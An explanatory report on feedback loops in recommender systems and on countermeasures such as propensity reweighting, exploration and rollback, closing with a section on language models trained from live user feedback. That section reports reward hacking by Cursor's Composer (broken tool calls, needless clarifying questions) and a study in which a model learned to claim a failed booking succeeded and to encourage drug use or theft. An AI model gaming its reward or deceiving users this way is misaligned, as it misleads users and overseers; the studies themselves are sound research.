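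Listening also changed in parts of the app that the experiment didn't alter, with plays rising by 10% and variety falling by 3%. People may have acquired new tastes, or they may have gone back to a podcast they had found on the home screen.

Spotify did not update either set of recommendations during the test, so personalization caused the narrowing without any retraining. A retraining loop might have strengthened the effect by training on the narrower listening, or weakened it by learning about tastes that music history doesn't reveal.

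Holtz and colleagues also summarize an observational study of Spotify by Anderson and colleagues (2020), which found that people's own choices were more varied than their algorithm-driven listening. People who came to listen more widely did so by relying less on algorithms, and people with varied listening were less likely to leave Spotify. People may turn to the algorithm when they want more of the same, so these results don't show that it narrowed anyone's listening.

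Other field experiments disagree about the direction of the effect. According to the same summary, Claussen and colleagues (2019) found that personalization narrowed what individuals read on a news site, even in sections that were not personalized. Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found that a recommender left individual variety unchanged or raised it slightly, while purchases overall became more concentrated. Lee and Hosanagar counted products, whereas Holtz and colleagues counted categories. Someone who moves from one comedy podcast to five would show more variety if podcasts were counted, but no change if categories were.

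### YouTube with and without the user's choices

To judge whether a recommender pushes people towards extreme videos, researchers need to know what those people would have watched without it. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) estimates this with automated accounts that copied the viewing of real people.

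The researchers took the viewing histories of 125 people from a panel that recorded desktop browsing in the United States. For each person, four accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the other three followed recommendations. One of these chose the top video in the sidebar, another chose a random video from the sidebar, and the third chose a random video from the homepage.

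On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the ones the real person had watched. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and large for those who watched the most far-right material. It hardly changed over the 60 videos, which is evidence against a steady shift toward extreme videos. After several far-right videos in a row, the recommendations were again more moderate than the person's own next choices.

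In another experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to a centrist viewer's videos. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, whether the earlier history had contained 30 videos or 120. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. New inputs could produce this adaptation to one account's behaviour without any change in the model's weights. The experiment also doesn't show how many days forgetting takes, because the accounts went through several months' worth of viewing in two or three days.

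The results apply only to YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce borderline content, and they don't cover phones. The scores also describe whole channels rather than individual videos. Even so, this is the strongest evidence here that users' choices account for more of the partisan viewing than the recommender does.

Liu and colleagues tested how recommendations affect opinions in experiments on a site that resembled YouTube. When three of four suggestions came from the same side instead of two, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives chose conservative ones 12 points more often. Picking at random from the longer same-side lists would have produced a rise of about 12 points, so the slant worked mostly by changing which videos were available. People in every group also chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than they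 would have by chance.

In one of Liu and colleagues' minimum-wage experiments, slanted recommendations produced small shifts in opinion, 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who began with a conservative video. The other comparisons showed no clear effect, although the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The recommendations came from a network of YouTube suggestions collected in advance, so no recommender retrained during the experiments.

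### What TikTok histories and audits can reveal

Researchers have obtained real TikTok viewing histories by asking users to request their data and donate it. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 9.2 million views by 347 people. The study labelled a video as exploiting a known interest if it was connected to something the person had done before, such as sharing a hashtag with a video they had recently liked. All other videos counted as exploration.

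By this measure, between 30% and 50% of the first thousand videos exploited known interests. Liking videos and following creators did the most to bring similar videos into the feed. The labels come from the researchers' rules, not from TikTok, and they can be wrong. Two videos may share a popular hashtag by coincidence, and TikTok may choose a video because the viewer lingered on a similar one, even if the two share no hashtag. To check the labels, Vombatkere and colleagues used random sequences and five automated accounts that each watched 1,000 videos.

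The histories show a feed adjusting to its users' actions. They don't show what those users would have watched on a different system, or whether TikTok retrained its model on a given response or only added it to the person's history.

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and remained valid only for a short time. In its own tests, accounts that liked videos at random got a wider range of topics at first, then a much narrower one after roughly 1,000 videos. An auditor who stopped after a few hundred videos would have concluded that liking videos broadens a feed.

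*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found that TikTok showed the audit's automated accounts more Republican-aligned than Democratic-aligned videos. To check whether popularity could explain this, the audit estimated what the accounts would have been shown if TikTok had chosen videos only by measures such as views, likes and followers. This comparison helps to detect a preference beyond popularity, but it isn't suitable for measuring amplification, because a video's views depend partly on how often TikTok recommended it. Treating views as a neutral baseline therefore removes some of the feedback loop's effect from the measurement.

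### Changing the feed on X, Facebook and Reddit

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent experiment on feeds, used a browser extension to test changes to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 Americans for six months around the 2024 presidential election. A control group of 2,729 kept the platforms' own ranking. The rest got one of five alternatives, which promoted posts likely to bridge political divides, demoted hostile posts, replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or appealed to both parties, or added news from reliable sources.

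Together, the five alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That is a small change, though the gap has grown by only about 0.6 points a year over recent decades. The effects on well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence were too small to detect. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.20, while time on X rose by 0.32.

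A platform that adopted such a ranking for everyone might see a larger effect, as Stray and colleagues expect, because creators would adapt and friends' feeds would change too. Feedback through training might also add to the effect, as in the repair-video example. The experiment captured almost none of that feedback, because a few thousand people's responses are a tiny part of the data used to train these platforms' models. It measured the direct effect of a different feed, although participants' new habits could still have altered their own later feeds. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so phones kept showing the ordinary feed.

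In earlier experiments around the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. They found no effect on polarization. The results from X by Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching off a ranking may be a poor test of its effects, because people kept following the conservative accounts they had found through it. After seven weeks, posts by conservative accounts were 9 percentage points, or 60%, more common in the chronological feeds of people who were assigned to the ranked feed than in those of people who never switched.

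This is a feedback loop through the accounts a person follows, and it would work even if the model never retrained. The estimate comes from the few hundred participants who recorded their feeds, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts and 58% fewer posts from news organizations. Its posts also had almost five times as many likes on average. As with views on TikTok, those likes are partly a result of earlier ranking.

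*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closer to testing a feedback loop. It reports a controlled experiment on how rankings that respond to engagement change an audience over time. Rewarding engagement and personalizing the ranking together made the audience more polarized and increased consumption of ideologically extreme material. This is causal evidence of amplification, but the loop worked through popularity rather than retrained model weights, and the experiment was not run on a live platform.

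### Effects that build slowly

A short experiment can miss an effect that grows with repetition. The experiments by Liu and colleagues could not reliably detect a shift smaller than 0.02, so they would probably have missed a shift of 0.001 per evening. That shift could add up to 0.1 after 100 evenings if none of it faded.

Effects don't always accumulate at a steady rate. Stray and colleagues summarize a ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, in which demoting hostile political posts narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by 2.1 points. At that rate, four months would have narrowed it by about 25 points. Stray and colleagues found a change of 1.5 points over a longer period. The treatments differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests this kind of effect levels off early. Tastes in music or videos might change differently, and none of the long experiments measured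 them.

Audits with automated accounts can't detect changes in taste, because the accounts have no tastes. A researcher can program an account to watch every repair video to the end, but it will never come to enjoy the videos or tire of them. Such an audit measures how a feed responds to fixed behaviour, but not the other half of the feedback loop, which is how users change in response to the feed.

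Copying real people's histories, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues did, doesn't remove this limit. Suppose someone began with centrist news and moved to far-right channels over four years because YouTube kept suggesting them. An account that copied the last few weeks of that history would get recommendations more moderate than the person's next choices. Researchers using this method would attribute the whole gap to the person's preferences, even if earlier recommendations had helped create those preferences. The method can show that the recommender isn't currently leading the person to more extreme channels, but not how the person came to prefer far-right ones.

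At the end of a long experiment, an operator could separate changes in the people from changes in the models by showing both groups the same videos for a few days, selected without using anyone's history. If the groups still chose differently, the difference would have to come from the people. If the difference disappeared, it would have come from what the models had been showing them.

Measuring the effect of training speed also requires separate data for each model. Tencent's test of a 20-minute delay varied how soon a model trained on live responses, but none of the experiments on variety or opinions varied this delay. If a fast and a slow model train on a shared log, the slow model will learn from hits that the fast one created, and the two feeds will look more alike than they would after a full launch. An operator could avoid this by running several models at each delay, training each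 only on its own users' responses, and then comparing across delays how varied the feeds become and how far models with the same delay diverge.

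## Limiting self-reinforcement: exploration, reweighting, validation and rollback

Some countermeasures have to be in place before the data arrive, because they depend on information that an operator can't recover later. The most basic piece of information is the propensity, the probability that the system would show an item. If the system records it with every exposure, training can give more weight to clicks on items that were unlikely to be shown.

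### Reweighting clicks

Suppose an app has one slot and fills it at random, showing item A with probability 0.9 and item B with probability 0.1. In 100 visits it shows A 90 times and gets 9 clicks, and shows B 10 times and gets 2 clicks. A has more clicks, but dividing each item's clicks by its propensity, the probability that the app shows it, estimates how many clicks it would have drawn if the app had shown it on all 100 visits. This gives 9/0.9 = 10 for A and 2/0.1 = 20 for B, so B ranks higher.

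Here the result is the same as comparing click rates, because the propensities are the same for everyone. The two differ when recommendations are personalized. Suppose 1,000 cyclists and 1,000 other people open an app that shows a repair video to half the cyclists and a tenth of the others. If 40% of cyclists and 10% of the others watch it when shown it, the log contains 210 watches from 600 exposures, a rate of 35%. Dividing each group's watches by its propensity gives 200/0.5 + 10/0.1 = 500 watches from 2,000 people, or 25%, which is the true average for the whole audience.

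Reweighting increases variance. B's estimate comes from two clicks that count ten times each, so one more accidental click would have raised it from 20 to 30. The standard error is about 3 clicks for A and 14 for B, so B's lead could easily be luck. Making B's estimate as precise as A's would take about 1,900 visits instead of 100.

Operators often cap the weights to reduce the variance, but a cap brings back some of the original bias. With a cap of 5, B's two clicks count for 10 and its lead over A disappears. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a less drastic method, which subtracts a baseline from each reward, and gives a formula for the baseline that minimizes the variance.

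Reweighting can't help an item with a propensity of zero, because the item has no clicks to reweight. Zero propensities are common because a recommender that always shows the highest-scoring item gives every other item a propensity of zero. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) points out that they also arise when a system never recommends the same item to someone twice. The paper's method fills these gaps with responses from other times when the system could have shown that person the item. In simulations, it improved recommendations more than earlier corrections did. But the basic version assumes that people's responses to an item never change, and it can't recover an item that never had a chance of appearing.

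Reweighting the data, even with perfect propensities, can't undo the recommender's effect on viewers' tastes. If months of recommended repair videos have made a viewer fond of the subject, the weighted estimate will accurately measure that acquired taste.

### Recording the right probability

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes Microsoft's Decision Service, which logs each choice and its probability at the moment of decision and adds the user's response later. The timing matters because later steps can change what users see, as when editors at MSN, Microsoft's news site, lock a story in place. If the log pairs the locked story with the probability of the story the model had chosen, the resulting weight is wrong.

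Fast updating makes this record harder to reconstruct afterwards. A system that delivers weights every ten minutes uses 144 versions of the model a day, each with its own propensities. The Decision Service therefore stores the model version's identifier with every choice, and engineers can rerun the random draw that produced that choice.

On MSN, the service picked a story uniformly at random 33% of the time. With 20 stories, each would have at least a 1.65% chance of appearing, so reweighting would count no click more than about 61 times. Even with this much randomness, click-through on one part of the homepage was over 25% higher than with the editors' ordering, and the number of sessions per user did not fall. Few services could randomize this much. MSN could because its editors had already selected the few dozen stories, so even a random choice was reasonable.

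### YouTube's correction

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, applied reweighting to one of the models that propose videos at YouTube. They could not log propensities because several recommenders had produced the data and the team did not control all of them. They trained an extra part of the network to estimate how likely the mixture of recommenders was to choose each video for a given user. Each example's weight is the new model's probability of choosing the video, divided by that estimate.

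Deliveries were also hours apart, and the model changed many times between them, so even the data from its own recommendations came from an older version. A shorter update lag would reduce that mismatch but would not affect the mismatch with the other recommenders.

A small simulation by Chen and colleagues shows what the correction prevents. Ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the old system shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without the correction, the new model chooses each item in proportion to its reward times its past exposure. That product is 10 × 1 for the best item and 1 × 10 for the worst, so the model picks the two equally often, each 4.5% of the time. With the correction, it learns to pick the best item every time.

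In a live test, the share of proposals from outside the most frequently proposed videos almost tripled. People watched 0.53% more videos, but total viewing time did not measurably change.

A model trained to pick the single best video is also poorly suited to a page that shows many. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by *K*(1 − *π*)<sup>*K*−1</sup>, where *K* is the number of videos the system draws for the page and *π* is the new model's probability of choosing the video on one draw. With *K* = 16, the multiplier is about 14 when *π* is 1% and almost zero when *π* is 50%, so training stops promoting a video that is already likely to appear. This raised viewing time by 0.85%.

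Raising the cap on the weights from about 20 to about 148 reduced viewing time by 0.52%, possibly because the model learned too much from a few lucky recommendations with huge weights. The lower cap adds some bias, but the reduction in variance was worth it.

Almost all the training data in these tests came from users of the existing model. The results therefore show that the correction works on data logged from another system, but not what happens when a corrected model trains mainly on its own data for months.

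*Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) tests such estimates at Netflix, which uses them to measure how much each row of titles on its homepage adds to viewing. The method requires at least 100 observations per row and keeps propensities between 0.0001 and 0.9999. In 11 A/B tests that removed rows from the homepage, the estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the measured effects.

Estimates are less useful for choosing between similar models. *Beyond IPS* (2026) compares five candidate models for ranking adverts in a system without logged propensities. The best candidate led the second by an estimated 0.15%, and their order reversed in 24 of 50 subsamples of the data. The paper recommends an A/B test in such cases.

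Correcting a whole session is harder still, because the weights for successive choices multiply. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, the session's weight is 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. Chen and colleagues kept only the factor for the current choice. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) keep several factors but limit their number. This raised the estimated reward on a public music dataset, but they did not test it on live users.

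### Showing items the model is unsure about

Reweighting needs items to have some chance of appearing, and exploration gives more of them that chance. Chen and colleagues ruled out picking at random from YouTube's whole catalogue because it would probably have led to inappropriate recommendations. Their system shortlists the videos the model rates highest and always shows the top few. It fills the other places by drawing from the rest of the shortlist according to the model's probabilities, so videos outside the shortlist still have no chance of appearing.

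Serving recommendations this way did not measurably change viewing time. To test whether the resulting data were useful, Chen and colleagues trained two models on equal amounts of data. About 5% of the first model's data came from randomized recommendations, while the second model's data included none. Viewing time was 0.07% higher among users who received the first model's recommendations, including randomized ones, than among users of the second model.

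In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested reserving places in the feed for new and little-watched videos on a short-video platform with billions of users. They gave each test group 5% of users and its own 5% of the videos, to stop videos discovered by one group from spreading to the other. All of a creator's videos went to the same group.

A video lost access to the reserved places once it had a set number of positive responses, and only responses after that point counted towards the results.

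| Positive responses after the help ended | Time allowed | Increase in videos passing this level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

These results are strong evidence that the ordinary system was overlooking videos that people would have liked. About 50% more videos became major hits once they had a fair start. Some of the increase came from creators making more successful videos when new work had a better chance.

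Su and colleagues warn that showing uncertain videos often lowers engagement at first, but they don't report how much the reserved places lower it. To estimate the long-run benefit, they ran a separate four-week test that hid a random part of the catalogue from each user. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. It was roughly proportional to the drop in the number of videos that could find an audience. This is indirect evidence for exploration, because losing existing favourites may hurt people more than new hits would please them. Su and colleagues also expect the benefit of a larger catalogue to level off eventually.

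A further experiment tested the value of the data alone. One model was trained on responses from users whose feeds included exploration, and another on responses to ordinary feeds. Both then served users in the same system, without exploration. Users of the first model were more satisfied, and its advantage kept growing for three months. A two-week test would have captured most of the harm from exploring and little of the benefit. Pooled A/B tests also favour systems that explore too little, so a company that relies on short, pooled tests is likely to explore less than it should.

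A less disruptive method concentrates exploration where the model is uncertain. The system ranks videos by a random draw around each predicted score, with variance

*σ*²*φ*<sup>T</sup>Σ<sup>−1</sup>*φ*,

where *φ* is the network's numerical description of a user and video together, Σ accumulates the descriptions in the training data so far, and *σ*² sets the overall amount of exploration. If the model has seen few similar cases, the draw varies widely, and the video sometimes ranks high.

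In a six-week test by Su and colleagues, positive responses to videos less than an hour old rose by 1.5%, and so did the number of satisfied users, though the size of that second increase isn't given here. When both users and videos were split into groups, the number of videos passing 1,000 responses in a week rose by 5.7%, about a tenth of the increase from reserved places. The system recalculated Σ<sup>−1</sup> only once per training run because the calculation takes a lot of computation. In a fast loop, a video could therefore collect thousands of responses while the system still treated it as uncertain.

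Splitting the catalogue also affects what people see. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) reports a two-month test in which every group had the same algorithm but a different share of the creators. With fewer creators, people engaged less with new posts and slightly more with established ones. Gains measured on 5% of a catalogue may therefore not exactly match those on the full catalogue.

Exploration has to continue as long as the loop runs. De Pasquale and colleagues note that a one-off correction may not last, because the same feedback can recreate the imbalance.

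### Checking new weights before release

Even well-chosen data can produce a bad update, for example after a logging error. In *Model Freshness Systems at Scale*, Meta describes three ways to release new weights, which differ in how much the weights are checked beforehand.

| Checks before release | Rollout | Meta's use |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough, taking tens of minutes | 10% of serving machines for 15 minutes, then the rest | Complete copies of a model |
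| Light, taking a few minutes | All at once, or in two stages a minute apart | Some partial updates |
| Basic sanity checks only | Immediate, with fast detection and rollback | Other partial updates |

The last option relies on failures being rare and doing less harm than fresher weights do good. Suppose immediate release raises engagement by 1%, which over a day equals the engagement from 14.4 minutes of normal use. A bad update that halves engagement for 10 minutes loses 5 minutes' worth, so immediate release would still be a net gain with two such failures a day. If the operator takes an hour to notice and reverse the update, each failure loses 30 minutes' worth, and one failure every two days roughly cancels the gain.

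This calculation covers only harm that shows up as lost engagement. An update that promoted dangerous videos might raise engagement and pass every automatic check.

Logged propensities allow a better check. The Decision Service uses them to estimate how a candidate model would perform on incoming traffic before it serves any users, and to compare it with a model known to be safe. Agarwal and colleagues suggest triggering an alert or a rollback when a model falls too far behind the safe one. The comparison avoids the log's bias towards the system that produced it, but like other propensity-weighted estimates, it can have high variance and so miss small losses.

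### Rolling back a bad update

Sima and colleagues gave Ekko, Tencent's system for delivering model updates quickly, a baseline model to help catch bad updates after release. The baseline handles a small share of traffic, usually under 1%, and trains on data several minutes older than the main model's. If the main model starts to perform worse than the baseline, a recent update is the likely cause. A monitoring program classifies the main model as healthy, corrupted or uncertain, and acts only after it has collected enough data for a reliable classification. If the main model is corrupted, the program first redirects users' requests to a healthy model.

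Rollback uses separate machines that queue recent updates and apply them only after the model passes the monitor's health check, so they always have a good copy. When the monitor triggers a rollback, training pauses and these machines compare the good copy with the current weights. They send only the values that differ, marked as newer than the corrupted ones so that the other machines accept them.

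In a test, returning a model to its state one minute earlier took 6.4 seconds, compared with 1,157 seconds for reloading a complete checkpoint. Neither figure includes the time for all copies of the model to reach the same state, and the 6.4 seconds also excludes the time to detect the fault.

Detecting a bad update can take much longer than rolling it back. Suppose the baseline gets 1,000 exposures a minute and 5% of them lead to clicks. If an update halves the main model's click rate, the difference from the baseline exceeds three standard errors in less than a minute. If the update lowers the rate by only a tenth, from 5% to 4.5%, reaching that threshold takes about 17 minutes. By then, a baseline that runs five minutes behind has trained on the same bad data, and the difference may have disappeared.

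The baseline is even less useful against slow drift. Suppose each ten-minute update makes feeds 0.01% less varied. The variety of feeds from a baseline one update behind would differ from the main model's by only 0.01%, too little to trigger any alarm. After 30 days and 4,320 updates, both models' feeds would be about 35% less varied than at the start.

A rollback also restores only the weights. The log still contains users' responses to the bad recommendations, and training on them again can bring back some of the damage. The operator can discard these responses, as Yandex does with data from trial models, or reweight them if the system recorded propensities. Neither measure reverses changes in users' habits or removes the accounts they followed in the meantime.

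### When to update less often

A longer interval between updates makes sense when the operator needs the time for something specific. If thorough checks take half an hour, a system that delivers weights every ten minutes has to skip them. If a typical fault takes 17 minutes to detect, the system will usually have sent out at least one more update by then, which makes the cause harder to find.

Much of the model may not need frequent updates. At Meta, updates to dense weights can be delayed longer than updates to item embeddings, although dense weights affect every recommendation. An operator could check the dense weights thoroughly and release them hourly, while releasing item embeddings immediately after basic checks.

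Delaying the training data can sometimes reduce bias without making model updates less frequent. The Decision Service holds every example for the same length of time before training, so that quick clicks on clickbait don't bias the model. On MSN, it held examples for 10 minutes, while the site received a new model every 5 minutes.

How much a delay hurts depends on the service. An extra half hour made little difference in ByteDance's replay of advert data, but a 20-minute delay on Tencent's short-video service was enough to change what people watched. A longer delay would also slow down fads while hardly affecting lasting tastes, and it would require smaller corrections.

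### A comparison group outside the loop

To detect drift over months, an operator needs a group of users whose recommendations don't come from the main model or its data. A series of successful A/B tests can't replace this group. Chen and colleagues explain that once YouTube launches an improvement, the new system supplies the data for the next experiment, so later results are no longer comparable with the earlier system. Ten launches could each raise viewing time slightly while feeds grew narrower, and no single test would measure the total change.

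A good design gives the comparison group a model that continues to train, but only on its own users' responses. The simplest alternative is to keep an old model with frozen weights, but that model would not be trained on new videos, and its users would soon differ from everyone else mainly because their recommendations were out of date.

On a service with 100 million users, the operator could set aside two groups of a million people for a year. One group's models would update every ten minutes and the other's once a day, with equally fresh inputs for both. The groups are the same size so that neither group's models have more training data. Dividing each group among five separately trained models would show how far models drift apart by chance.

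People in these groups would probably get somewhat worse recommendations, since each model would learn from only 200,000 users. The main loop would also still affect them, because creators would make videos to suit the main ranking and friends would share the videos it made popular. Both influences would make the groups more alike and hide some of the main loop's effect. The groups would also need separate popularity counts, or the main system's hits would affect their models through the inputs.

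Every few months, the operator could show both groups the same randomly selected videos for a day, to check whether the fast group's tastes had narrowed or only its feeds. A new ranking might restore variety in the feeds but might not change people's tastes back.

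## Applying the evidence to language models updated from user feedback

Some companies now train language models much as others train recommenders. They serve a model, record how people respond to its output and change its weights within hours. The best-documented examples come from Cursor, a code editor renamed Grok Build at the end of November 2026 (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

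### A reward for showing nothing

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit each time they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports more than 400 million requests a day. RL is reinforcement learning, which here treats each acceptance or rejection as a reward.

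Wrong suggestions distract people, so the model needs to learn when to show nothing. GitHub's Copilot used a separate small model for this in 2022, which took 11 features as input and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

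0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximizes the reward makes a suggestion only above that level. More generally, if the reward is *a* for an acceptance and −*b* for a rejection, the threshold is *b*/(*a* + *b*). Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they got about as much help with fewer interruptions. For the same requests, the number accepted hardly changes whatever the starting rate, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If the old model made 100 suggestions and people accepted 30, the new one would make 79, with 30 accepted and 49 rejected instead of 70.

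The new model also changed the data it would receive, since users can't accept or reject a suggestion they never see. Suppose users would accept half of its suggestions in some unusual programming language, but early bad luck has trained it to make one only 1% of the time. If *π* is the probability that the model makes a suggestion and *p* is the probability that a user accepts it, the average push from training is proportional to *π*(1 − *π*)(*p* − 0.25). That push is about 25 times weaker when *π* is 1% than when it is 50%, so training corrects the mistake very slowly. The unlucky video in the earlier example disappeared from a feed in the same way.

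### Composer's five-hour cycle

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026), Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, from people's sessions with the current version. It converts people's responses into rewards and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, and people usually respond to an edit within an hour, so their response time is a fairly small part of the total.

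In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of its edits that stayed in people's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report margins of error or how long the test ran.

Jackson and colleagues do describe two ways Composer learned to exploit the reward. In one, the exploit involved the tool calls Composer makes to read files or run commands. Some of these calls were broken, and Cursor at first left those examples out of the training data. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a broken call could never earn a negative reward. Training probably made ordinary attempts at those tasks less likely, since most were penalized, but left broken calls unpenalized, so they made up a growing share of attempts. Cursor now trains on broken calls as negative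 examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they noticed the problem.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Some clarifying questions are useful, but nothing in the reward ever made it better to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor's engineers noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilized.

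Composer could ask a question instead of making an edit, much as Tab can show nothing instead of making a suggestion. A programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing, but one who asked for an edit and got a question has to answer it and wait. The reward could include a penalty for this. With Tab's reward values, editing has a higher expected reward than asking when the chance of success is above 25% if a question gets a reward of 0, or above 15% if it gets -0.1. Cursor hasn't published its new reward.

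An exploit like this can even improve one of the A/B measures. Suppose 80 of every 100 edits stay in the code. If the model stops making the 20 riskiest edits, 10 of which would have stayed, 70 of the remaining 80 stay and the rate rises from 80% to 87.5%. An operator would need to track how often the model edits as well as what share of its edits stay.

### What on-policy data can correct

Jackson and colleagues concede that reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers want, is a bigger risk in training on live use than in simulation. But they say a fast live loop might still be safer, because its data are on-policy (produced by the version of the model being trained) and because real users expose cheating.

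The policy-gradient method behind Tab estimates how a small change in the weights would affect the average reward. It samples the model's outputs, and for each output *a* in situation *s* it moves the weights in the direction

*R* × ∇log *π*(*a*|*s*),

where *R* is the reward and *π*(*a*|*s*) is the probability the model gave that output. The average is correct only if the samples come from the current model. After an update, the old samples describe a model that no longer exists.

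A language model's operator could reweight the old samples, as YouTube does with its recommendations, and can compute the exact probability of every output. But the weights multiply across tokens, as they do across the choices in a recommendation session, and a response can be hundreds of tokens long. Collecting new data is often more practical. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new Tab model and gather data for the next step.

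Fresh data can also stop training from going too far. Suppose slightly shorter explanations reduce complaints. If Cursor made ten updates using feedback on the old version, each would push towards shorter explanations, even after they had become too short to be useful. If it collected new feedback after each update, complaints would return once explanations became too short, and training would push towards longer ones.

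A slow cycle can also produce on-policy data. An operator could release a model, collect responses for a week, make one update and release the result, but it would make far fewer updates a year. Frequent deliveries of new weights don't guarantee on-policy data either. Yandex's Sona has usually replaced the weights in use four or five times before a response affects them. Cursor's short cycle makes on-policy training practical at a useful pace.

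Fresh data also help only if the reward falls when the model's behaviour gets worse. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when the reward doesn't fall. They collected approval and disapproval from simulated users of a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3, updated the model, and repeated the process with responses to the latest version, so the data were on-policy at every round. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

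In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user and the booking tool returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool's output, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit theft, because those users approved of encouragement. Other models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in similar ways. The users were themselves language models that the researchers had prompted to reward bad answers in certain situations, so the experiment shows how training on such feedback changes a model but doesn't measure how many real people give it.

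### Faults that users notice and faults they reward

Jackson and colleagues argue that people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a benchmark, so each exploit becomes a kind of bug report, provided the reward captures what users want. Both of Composer's exploits failed that condition. Users may well have found the broken calls and needless questions annoying, but the reward didn't reflect their annoyance. Jackson and colleagues explain how only one of the exploits was discovered, and in that case engineers found it by monitoring a rate that the reward left out.

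Whether users can expose a fault depends partly on what they can see. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small language models every night on the day's attempts that a separate, fixed model judged successful from simulated users' reactions. In an online-shopping test, users knew whether the model had bought the right thing, but some thanked it even when it had failed. One version of the judge often wrongly counted these thanks as approval, and three of the five models trained with it fell to scores of 0 to 3 out of 100 after the first night. With a stricter judge that checked for a clear verdict on the result, four of five models still scored 53 to 60 after two weeks. Models trained on the true outcomes scored about 63.

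In a customer-service test, the customers couldn't see the database that held the result, so they sincerely thanked the model after many failures. The strict judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it chose for training were failures. The table shows the average share of test tasks that three copies of the larger, 1.7-billion-parameter model completed before training and after 30 days.

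| Training signal | Airline | Retail | Telecom (never practised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
| Customer's reaction | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |

The airline results show the clearest harm from trusting customers who couldn't check the work. The telecom scores fell under both signals, so some of the damage came from narrow training rather than bad feedback. Each test was small, and Kongsilp treats changes of less than about ten points as noise.

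Programming is a favourable case for Cursor's argument, because code that crashes is easy to notice. But a programmer may keep an edit for months before finding that it contains a security flaw, and until then the edit counts as a success.

Users can also reward a fault they notice. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a model to predict which chatbot replies would get a heart from real users. They used its predictions as one of three rewards for a chatbot, alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested two strengths of the new reward on live traffic.

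| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

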